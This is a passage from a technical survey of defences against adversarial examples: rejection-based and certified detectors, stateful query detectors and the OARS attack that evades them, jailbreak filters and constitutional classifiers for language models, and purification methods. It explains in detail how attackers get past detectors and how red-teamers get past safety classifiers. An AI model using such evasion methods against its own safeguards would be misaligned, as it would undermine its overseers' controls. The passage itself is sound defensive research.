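The test rejects a strip along each decision boundary. Suppose every clean image is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary and the strip extends ε/4 on each side. An attacker with budget ε can get at most ε/4 past the boundary, which is still inside the strip, so the test rejects every image that the attacker pushes across. The system also correctly labels any image perturbed by less than ε/2, because the image has not reached the strip. A wider strip would stop larger attacks but reject more clean images. For CIFAR-10, the defender chose a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4/255, to keep the rejection rate for correctly labelled clean images near 5%.

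To evade CPR, an attacker needs an image x̂ for which both x̂ and T(x̂) get the same wrong label j. The adaptive attack maximises

log p_j(x̂) + log p_j(T(x̂))

for each wrong label in turn and uses BPDA to get a gradient through the search. For the best CIFAR-10 system, accuracy fell from 61.5% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, to 57.2% under this one.

The paper reports adaptive attacks on several rejecting systems, all with the same limit of about 5% of clean images rejected. The table shows its losses converted into robust accuracy with detection on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version. In the last column, rejecting an image counts as an error if the perturbation is at most 5% of the 8/255 budget.

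| System | 8/255 | 16/255 | 8/255, small changes need a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 49.9% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Pang: corrected confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% | 48.7% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 56.7% | 17.1% | 56.7% |
| **TRADES with CPR** | **57.1%** | **21.9%** | **57.1%** |

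With 1,000 images, a difference of one or two percentage points could be chance, so Pang's method is no better here than a plain confidence threshold. CPR's gain of about seven points is more convincing, but its designers devised the attacks used to test it. The result is plausible by Tramèr's test, since known classifiers do better at half the perturbation budget.

CPR's protection depends on being allowed to reject inputs. If every rejection counts as an error, the best CIFAR-10 system's accuracy falls from 57% to 46%. The drop is much larger on MNIST, where the TRADES version had a robust accuracy with detection of 95.8% at a budget of 0.3, but attacks could force a rejection or a wrong label for 99.6% of the digits.

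The test also slows every prediction. With ten PGD steps, each image requires ten forward-backward passes plus two ordinary predictions.

### A separate verifier for an existing classifier

All these methods train or retrain the classifier, which an operator may be unable or unwilling to do. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier f unchanged and train a second network g, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For a clean image x with true label y and a chosen wrong label r, the training attack looks for an image u within 8/255 that minimises

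CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term makes the classifier return r, and the second lowers the verifier's probability for the true label. The third makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of clean images of class r. It uses a "signature" of up to 256 activations that best separate those clean images from attacks aimed at r.

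The verifier then trains on the attacked image x̃ as well as the clean one:

loss = CE(g(x), y) + 1.5 · CE(g(x̃), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x) ‖ g(x))

The last term penalises the verifier for departing from the classifier's probabilities on clean images. In use, the system needs neither the signatures nor the activations. The classifier chooses a label, and the detector's score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for that label:

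A(x) = 1 − p_g( f(x) | x )

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the classifier labels an attacked image of a truck "ship", and the verifier gives "truck" 70% and "ship" 4%. The score is 0.96, and the system rejects the image if the threshold for "ship" is below 0.96.

Each test used 1,000 successful attacks, all on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the verifier flagged about 5.5% of clean inputs and let through 57% of successful L∞ attacks at 8/255. Four standard detectors let through between 98% and 100% of attacks on their own scores. The verifier did about as well against two L∞ attacks that it had not trained on, letting through 57.5% and 57.1%. It let through 57% on SVHN and 51% on STL-10.

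Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on joint attacks. In a comparison on one trained system, the bypass rate was 53.8% with this training and 99.8% without it. Removing the signatures slightly improved detection, lowering the average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but the verifier then labelled fewer clean images correctly.

Even with signatures, the verifier is less accurate than the classifier on the same clean CIFAR-10 images, at 85.7% against 93.4%. This weakens the detector, though it does not directly produce wrong labels, since the classifier still chooses them. At least 7.7% of clean images are ones the classifier gets right and the verifier gets wrong, but the threshold allows only about 5.5% of clean images to be flagged, so the system has to accept some that the verifier would label differently. An attacker can also succeed without the verifier's agreement,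 as long as the verifier gives the wrong label a modest probability.

On CIFAR-10, 96% of successful L2 attacks with a radius of 3.0 got past the detector. That radius is six times RobustBench's L2 budget. By Tramèr's reduction, a detector that withstood such attacks would imply a classifier far more robust than any in his survey. The failure is little evidence of how the detector handles small L2 attacks.

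On STL-10, only 38% of the L2 attacks passed, probably because the same radius is a tighter limit on larger images. A perturbation at the radius of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 14/255. If the study used STL-10 images at their full 96 × 96 size, it changes each value by less than 5/255.

The bypass rate alone does not show how useful the whole system is. Tramèr's union bound gives a rough robust accuracy with detection for CIFAR-10. This is arithmetic from the reported rates, not a result in the paper:

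100% − (5.5% false positives + 57.2% misses + 7.0% clean error) ≈ 30%

The bound is slightly pessimistic because the misses were counted only among images that the classifier got right. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 34%. But each attack aimed at one assigned label, and an attacker who tried all nine wrong labels would probably get more images through.

By the reduction, 30% at 8/255 corresponds to a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% that known classifiers reach. The claim is therefore plausible. It is also modest, because Pang and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, ResNet-18, that labelled 48.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 without rejecting any. The verifier's advantage is that it leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier still labels 93% of clean images correctly, compared with about 83% for an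 adversarially trained ResNet-18. An operator who cannot accept that loss can get some protection from the verifier by running one more pass through a network.

### Proving that every attack fails or is rejected

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, add a rejection class to the classifier, as Grosse and colleagues did, but train it so that a proof is possible. For an image with true label y, the proof has to show that for every image x̂ within the budget and every wrong label i,

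max( z_y(x̂), z_⊥(x̂) ) > z_i(x̂)

Here z_y, z_⊥ and z_i are the logits of the true label, the rejection class and the wrong label. If the condition holds, no attack within the budget can make the system output the wrong label. If the system also labels the clean image correctly, the image counts towards certified robust accuracy with detection.

No one can test every x̂, so the method uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, inputs with midpoints c and half-widths r give outputs with

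midpoint = W·c + b, half-width = |W|·r

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, by up to 0.1 each. One unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Another computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the output is the first minus the second, interval arithmetic puts it between −0.6 and 0.4. But the output simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.2. The computed range is too wide because it combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest of the other, and no single image produces both.

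Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the bounds are useless for most ordinary networks. Training therefore has to keep them tight. As *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* sets out, the loss has three terms. One is the worst-case loss for the true label and another is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The third covers rejection:

max over x̂ of min( loss of y against the wrong labels, loss of ⊥ against the wrong labels )

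Because the term takes a minimum, either a correct label or a rejection makes it small. Sheikholeslami and colleagues replace the worst cases with upper bounds from the intervals and minimise those bounds. This kind of training makes clean accuracy hard to maintain, so on CIFAR-10 they weight the clean term at 2.9 and the rejection term at 1.

Their certified accuracy with detection is 37% at 8/255, close to that of a certified classifier at half the budget. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* trained a network with the same loss but used PGD instead of the bounds, and the network kept 46.7% accuracy under adaptive attacks at 8/255. The networks differ, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. The 37% is proved to hold against every attack within the budget, whereas a stronger attack could still lower the 46.7%.

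A single rejection class may be too simple to cover all the attacks around an image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several, and rejects an input if any of them scores highest. An extra layer could merge them into one class without changing any decision, but the interval bounds could widen further in that layer. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore keep the classes separate when verifying the network. Training initially sent all the adversarial examples to a few of the rejection classes, so they added a penalty that balances the load. They report higher certified accuracy with no loss of standard accuracy.

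Another kind of proof limits how fast the logits can change as the input changes. If changing the input by a distance r can alter the gap between the top two logits by at most L·r, a gap of 6 with L = 4 guarantees that the label stays the same for any change smaller than 1.5. A detector can reject inputs whose guaranteed distance is too short. If L is larger than necessary, the proof underestimates the safe distance and the detector rejects harmless images. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* illustrate this problem with their high false-positive rates.

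### Masking out a patch

A proof that covers small changes to every pixel does not cover an adversarial patch, which can change a small area of the image completely. Tramèr notes that there is a separate line of certified defences against patches. A detector can exploit the fact that a patch leaves most of the image unchanged.

A simple certified detector runs the classifier on several copies of the image, each with a blank mask covering a different part. The mask positions must be close enough together that, wherever a patch of the permitted size appears, at least one mask completely hides it. The system returns a label only if the original and all the masked copies get that label, and otherwise rejects the image.

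Suppose the system accepts a clean picture of a truck, so every masked copy gets the label "truck". An attacker now adds a patch. One of the masks covers the whole patch, so that masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean picture and also gets the label "truck". The system accepts a picture only if all its labels agree, so the attacker can cause a rejection but not a wrong label. The proof does not depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows, and the classifier itself need not be robust.

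Every clean image that the system accepts and labels correctly therefore has a guarantee as well. The drawbacks are that the system rejects some clean images and must make many predictions for each image. For a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, masks of exactly that size need 784 positions, one for each place the patch could be. Masks of 12 × 12 pixels need only 16 positions, but each hides 14% of the picture and may cover a small object entirely, and the system will then probably reject the image even if it is clean. The guarantee holds only for the patch size and number of patches that the designer planned for. Allowing two patches anywhere in the image means testing every pair of the 12 × 12 masks, which raises the number of masked copies from 16 to 136.

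## Detection when the attacker can only send queries

Many commercial models run behind a service that only lets customers send an input and read the answer. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the label. An attacker with only this access cannot compute the model's gradient directly. But the service receives every query the attacker makes while searching for an adversarial example, so the defender can examine the whole search and not just the finished example.

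An attacker without gradients can still estimate them. The NES attack (short for natural evolution strategies) adds n small random patterns u_i to the current image x and measures the loss for each:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ L(x + σ·u_i) · u_i

The number σ sets the size of the patterns. Patterns that raise the loss weigh more in the sum, so the result points roughly in the direction that increases the loss. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original picture, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. Both methods can take thousands of queries, mostly with nearly identical images, and ordinary customers rarely send such a series.

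### From watermarks to query histories

The idea of watching for such sequences predates its use against adversarial examples. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in a picture or recording that a detector, such as one in a media player, can recognise. A pirate with access to the detector can alter the file gradually until the detector no longer finds the mark. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, pointed out that someone attacking a classifier does much the same thing, since both look for a small change that crosses a decision boundary. They borrowed "stateful" defences, which remember earlier queries, from watermarking. Their experiment was on model theft (reconstructing a decision tree from its answers), not adversarial examples.

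Most stateful detectors follow one rule. They convert each query x into a set of features H(x), store it, and act if the new query is too similar to a stored one:

flag x if similarity( H(x), H(z) ) > τ for some earlier query z

According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the designs differ mainly in their choice of H.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used a small neural network as H. It turns an image into a code of 256 numbers, and its training loss is

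‖e_i − e_p‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖² )

The first term pulls together the codes e_i and e_p, which belong to an image and an altered copy of it. The second term pushes apart the codes e_j and e_n, which belong to two different images, until they are a distance m apart. After this training, rotating or brightening an image should barely change its code, even though nearly every pixel changes.

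The detector keeps a separate history of queries for each account and computes the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbors in that history. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears the history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them all in random order.

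An attacker has to open a new account after every detection, so the number of detections measures how hard an attack is to carry out. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), a label-only attack that follows the decision boundary took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries, which is the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

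Chen and colleagues also devised an adaptive attack called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by changing its brightness, and hopes the label stays informative. The best disguise came from a network trained to alter images heavily without changing their labels. With this disguise, NES succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections on average. A version of the detector that compared pixels instead of codes caught this attack only 12 times.

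How much 97 detections hinder an attacker depends on the price of an account. An attacker who can open a hundred accounts does not have to wait between detections. With only one account, the attacker would have to wait for the query history to expire 97 times, which would take 9,700 hours, or about 13 months, if the service keeps queries for 100 hours. Storing those queries is cheap. At the limit of 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service then imposed, 100 hours of queries from one user come to 10.8 million codes, which take up 5.5 GB and would have cost the provider about $0.14 a month.

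Later attacks needed far fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six undisguised attacks against this detector, including versions of the two that Chen and colleagues had tried. At least 98% of attempts succeeded, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts depending on the attack. NES needed 18 and the boundary-following attack needed 14. Easier conditions probably explain part of the difference, since this version of NES could read the probabilities and this boundary-following attack was untargeted.

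### Blacklight's fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their detector therefore keeps one history for all customers, and it rejects suspicious queries instead of banning whoever sent them. A shared history grows quickly, so both storage and search have to be cheap. Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint:

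1. It rounds the pixel values in steps of 50, which leaves about six levels.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It adds a secret value, the salt, to each run and computes a hash, a number that looks random and that nobody can practically convert back into pixels.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes and rejects the query if more than 25 of them also appear in one stored fingerprint.

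Changing a single pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces about 0.33 hashes out of the 50 in the fingerprint. An attacker who doesn't know the salt cannot tell which runs produced those 50 hashes.

A rough calculation shows how much two queries must differ to avoid detection. Suppose they differ by 1 of 255 brightness levels at every value, and the values are spread evenly within the rounding steps. About 2% of values then move to a different step, and 0.98^20, or 67%, of the runs stay unchanged. The fingerprints share about 33 hashes, so Blacklight rejects the query. If the queries differ by 8 levels, 16% of values move and only 3% of the runs stay unchanged. The fingerprints then share only one or two hashes, too few for Blacklight to reject the query.

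Each query's fifty 32-byte hashes take 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 1.6 GB. Looking up a fingerprint among 100,000 others took a few milliseconds, while comparing one ImageNet picture pixel by pixel with a million stored ones took 23 minutes. The service can delete the stored hashes and choose a new salt once a day. Li and colleagues calculated that an attacker who stopped at every rejection and resumed after the next reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack on CIFAR-10.

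Blacklight was tested against five attacks on four datasets, with up to 100,000 queries allowed per image, and no attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it recognised at least 96% of the queries from four of the attacks and 69% of those from the fifth. Chen and colleagues' detector recognised less than 2%, largely because it clears its history after each detection. A persistent attacker with many accounts got past that detector between 78% and 100% of the time.

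Adaptive attackers did no better against Blacklight in this evaluation. Li and colleagues added noise to the queries, shifted and rotated them, and raised the attack's step size, but Blacklight still detected every attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Using the rejections as a guide

The attacker can also learn from each rejection that the detector has classified two images as similar. Feng and colleagues use this information in their attack, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling). Before estimating a gradient, the attacker uses binary search to find the smallest amount of noise at which the detector accepts most noisy copies of the image. At each step, the attacker sends a few copies, then increases the noise if too many are rejected and reduces it otherwise. The attacker then draws random patterns of the chosen strength and replaces any that the detector rejects. The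 attacker uses the same procedure to set the step size and the precision of the search for the decision boundary, and doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

OARS can be added to existing attacks. The table shows success rates against Blacklight on 100 images, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. All successful images stayed within the budget of 0.05. Without OARS, these attacks all scored 0%.

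| Attack | Service returns | CIFAR-10 with OARS | ImageNet with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | probabilities | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | probabilities | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Some of these rates are well below 100%, but an attacker can pick the best method for the target. Blacklight made attacks more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a detector and about 1,540 with one, which adds less than a dollar at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

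A stricter threshold does not stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues relaxed Blacklight's definition of "similar" so that it would reject more queries. The false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The Square attack succeeded 95% of the time when Blacklight ran together with PIHA, another stateful detector. The defender could return random labels instead of open rejections, to hide from the attacker that a query was rejected, but then a customer who sends the same picture twice may get a wrong label for an unaltered image.

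The earlier tests had missed this weakness because they disguised the queries with noise without using the detector's responses to adjust it. Noise that is too weak leaves the fingerprints similar, while noise that is too strong ruins the gradient estimate. OARS uses the detector's responses to find a noise level between the two.

### False alarms and the 2026 reply

A false alarm does more damage when it closes an account than when it rejects a single query. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sent 10,000 unrelated images could expect about ten flags.

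Real customers also send images that resemble each other. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors for this reason when they compare only single pairs of queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) measured the effect in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* by giving Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of stills from a fixed camera. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.

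Their own detector works in two phases. The first looks for similar queries, as Blacklight does, but rounds more coarsely and at random, and tolerates more false alarms. The second examines how the model's probability for the first image's label develops over at least 15 similar queries. It uses the Ljung–Box statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρ_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρ_k is the correlation between the sequence of probabilities and the same sequence k steps later. Frames from a camera should produce small, unrelated fluctuations, so Q stays low. An attacker builds each query on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift, which raises Q. In tests with sequences of 50 queries, the detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of 300 harmless sequences, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that the second phase reduces false alarms, at least for attackers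 who make no effort to hide the drift.

The evidence on OARS is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested only its first phase, on 20 images from each dataset, with the HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks. None succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they write that OARS does succeed, but only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its purpose.

A more serious problem is that OARS also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in the same test, whereas Feng and colleagues report 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Because the attacks failed even against a detector with a known weakness, their failure against the new detector is little evidence that it is robust. The ImageNet test is more informative, since OARS beat Blacklight there on 35% and 55% of images and the new detector on none. But with 20 images, zero successes are compatible with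 a true success rate of up to about 14%. The evaluation also omits NES and Square, which exploit the model's output probabilities.

Lee and colleagues found that OARS needs about twice as much noise to evade their detector as to evade Blacklight. But that noise is in the probing queries and need not end up in the final image. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Blacklight stayed within the budget even though their probes were noisy. The results therefore suggest that the new detector makes OARS harder to carry out, but do not establish that OARS works only with heavy noise.

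### Attacks prepared elsewhere

Query history can't reveal an attacker who makes no suspicious queries. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it offline, and send the service only the finished image. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect this and recommend combining it with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the error rate under one transferred attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, slightly above the new classifier's 14.6% error rate on clean images. The old classifier's error rate on clean images was 7.8%, so the training nearly doubled it.

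A query history also offers no protection against an attacker who will accept any mistake. If a classifier mislabels 8% of clean images, the attacker can expect to find an error after submitting about 13 clean images, which need not resemble each other.

Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly to stateful systems, because their answer to an image depends on earlier queries. A stateful detector could therefore resist query attacks without implying a better classifier. But it protects only against the attacker's search for an adversarial example, and it needs the model's parameters to stay secret.

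### Perplexity filters for text

Rejection is much more common in services built on language models. The attacker there usually wants a "jailbreak", an input that makes the model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. (Detectors for images sent to vision-language models appear under "Detectors that compare an input with clean data".)

The definitions used for images do not carry over well to text. The attacker can write anything, and there is no small perturbation budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two texts with no words in common can express the same request. There is often no clean original with a true label, so nobody can check the system's answer against the correct answer to the original. People have to judge harm by what a text means and what answering it would enable, and they can disagree about borderline cases. Evaluations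 therefore count the harmful answers the system gave and the harmless requests it refused.

One simple filter measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with n tokens w_1 to w_n is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A string of unrelated fragments with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. A filter with a threshold of 100 would accept the first text and reject the second.

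Such a filter takes little compute and needs no examples of attacks. It shares a weakness with image detectors that look for unusual pixel statistics, because it measures whether a text is unusual, not whether it is harmful. Program code, lists of names, typing errors and languages the model knows poorly can all have high perplexity, while a clearly worded harmful request has low perplexity.

### Classifiers that judge meaning

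Developers therefore also train classifiers to recognise harmful content. The AI company Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its "constitution" is a written description of the kinds of content to block, with a second part on harmless content. The second part mattered for security as well as convenience, because the classifiers were less robust without it. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as the model produces it, so the service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

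A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for one group of users. A filter against chemical weapons will seldom refuse someone who asks for a cooking recipe, but it may often refuse a chemistry student. If 1% of requests concern chemistry and the filter refuses 10% of those and nothing else, the overall refusal rate is only 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore examines refusals of chemistry-related queries separately.

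Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four systems. The oldest has separate classifiers for input and output. The next uses one "exchange" classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, because an answer such as "the second one is stronger" can't be interpreted without the question. The third is a cascade, in which a first classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second. The production version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds very little computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate exchange classifier.

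A cascade saves computation because most traffic is harmless. If the full classifier adds 25% to the computation for an answer and the first stage sends it 4% of exchanges, the average increase is 1%, plus the small amount the first stage uses. False alarms also fall, since both stages have to flag an exchange before the service blocks it. But any harmful exchange the first stage misses gets through. If the first stage sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%.

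Red-teamers, people paid to look for ways past the classifiers, spent thousands of hours testing the 2025 system. Some systems were tested more than others, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries. Three vulnerabilities in 60,000 queries would give a rate of 0.05. The query count includes only users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because others may have joined the bounty programme for a different purpose, and counting their harmless queries would have made the systems look safer. The cut-off would also exclude a red-teamer skilled enough to be rarely refused.

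The rate is useful for comparing systems when the attackers and conditions are similar. It is less useful for judging the worst case, since a single vulnerability that works for many different requests can do more damage than several that each work once. As with image detectors, results against fixed attacks do not reliably show how well a defence works. In 2025, researchers overcame most of twelve published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one.

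### A limit on cheap filters

A filter must use much less computation than the model it protects, since otherwise screening a query could take as much computation as answering it. As a result, a large model may understand text that its smaller filter cannot interpret. Cryptographic work from 2025 proves that, for some language models, no such filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model and that certain mathematical puzzles cannot be solved faster than a set minimum time.

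The proof shows that such models and prompts can exist. It does not show that filters for current models fail, how often they fail, or how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to exploit the gap. It also does not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model. A filter that catches most real attacks can be worth having even if it can't catch all possible ones.

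## Restoring the input and reverse-engineering the attack

A system that restores its input has to estimate what the image looked like before the attack, and it must do this before it answers. Most such systems use a network that has learned from clean images what images of that kind look like. Investigators use reverse engineering to find out what the attacker did. They can usually do this later, from a stored copy of the input.

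### MagNet: reject distant inputs, repair the rest

Meng and Chen (2017) combine rejection with restoration in *MagNet*. They assume that clean images lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, learns the shape of this surface from clean images alone. It should reproduce clean images accurately and move images slightly off the surface back towards it.

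MagNet processes an input x in two steps:

1. A detector measures the reconstruction error E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's copy, and rejects x if the error exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, two more detectors use the copy as a probe and compare the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x).
2. If every detector accepts x, the classifier labels AE(x) instead of x. Meng and Chen call the autoencoder in this role a "reformer".

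The two steps suit different attacks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner examples with a small margin for the wrong label lay close to the surface, and the reformer usually repaired them. Examples with a large margin lay farther away, so the detectors caught them. Protection was weakest at intermediate margins, but still above 80%.

Meng and Chen count a rejection as a correct decision on an attacked image. By that measure, MagNet was correct at least 99.2% of the time against nine of ten attacks on MNIST and 92.0% of the time against the other. On CIFAR-10, the figures ranged from 76.3% to 100%. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence. Six of the ten MNIST attacks were also weak, leaving the unprotected classifier at least 72% accurate.

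Meng and Chen did not claim to stop a fully informed attacker. When they attacked the classifier and one reformer together, with the detectors removed, accuracy fell to about zero. To counter this, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each input. An image made to defeat one autoencoder usually failed against the other seven, and average accuracy was about 81%. Accuracy would be roughly this high if the attack worked only when the defender picked the same autoencoder, since 7/8 of 92.5% is about 81%.

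However, nothing forces the attacker to target only one autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for an image that defeated all of them:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖² + c · Σ ℓ(R_j(x̂)) + d · Σ max( D_j(x̂) − τ_j, 0 )

R_j is the j-th reformer, and ℓ is low when the classifier gives the reformed image the attacker's chosen label. D_j is the j-th detector's score, and τ_j is its threshold. Carlini and Wagner set their thresholds to flag 1% of clean images, ten times the rate they attribute to the real defender, so that their adversarial images would pass the defender's detectors by a margin.

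They then tried the images on a separately trained MagNet whose parameters the attack had not used. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 distance was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an unprotected classifier. MagNet therefore failed under the conditions for which its designers had proposed the random choice.

Some attackers who are unaware of MagNet do better against it than the original tests suggest. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against these attacks than against L2 attacks, even though the attacker does not try to evade it.

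### Defense-GAN: the nearest generated image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images and then search for the generated image closest to the input:

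z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier labels G(z*) instead of x. The search for z* runs a fixed number of gradient-descent steps from each of several random values of z, because a single start may end at a poor match.

The search can remove some perturbations but not others. Suppose the generator can produce only two-pixel images whose pixels are equal, and the clean image is (0.6, 0.6). If the attacker changes it to (0.7, 0.5), the nearest image the generator can produce is (0.6, 0.6), so the search removes the perturbation. If the attacker changes it to (0.7, 0.7), the generator can produce that image exactly, so the whole perturbation remains.

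Samangouei and colleagues report that the method works consistently against several attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They argue that even an attacker who knows everything will struggle, because computing a gradient requires working backwards through the whole search. This argument relies on gradient masking, so it gives the defence little support. An attacker could also search over z for a generated image that is close to the original and gets the wrong label. The defence should leave such an image nearly unchanged, and finding it doesn't require a gradient through the defender's search.

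A restorer can also make the damage worse. APE-GAN uses a GAN to train a network that converts attacked images directly into clean-looking ones. Carlini and Wagner treated that network as part of the classifier, ran their usual attack and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the attack had to move images an average distance of 2.17, compared with 2.04 without the defence. The restored images were farther from the originals than the attacked images were (5.8 against 4.3 by their measure), and the restorer had made the faint lines added by the attack bolder.

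### Diffusion purification: add noise, then remove it

By 2022, purification usually did worse than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, hoped to change this with better generative models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. Their method, DiffPure, starts from a noisy version of the attacked image x_a instead:

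x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · η

Each value of η is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The setting t* lies between 0 and 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases, so a higher t* means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, from t* back to 0, and the classifier labels the result.

With α = 0.9, for example, each pixel keeps about 95% of its value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 of the brightness range lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.063, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

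*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones, but the two can still be distinguishable. In the example, a perturbation that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image still moves the noisy image by about ten standard deviations in the direction of the perturbation, because the random noise mostly cancels out in that direction. The diffusion model still has to remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise, and an informed attacker can look for a pattern that the model will keep as part of the picture.

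A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. In terms of α, it states that with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + ½ · log(1/α) · C_s

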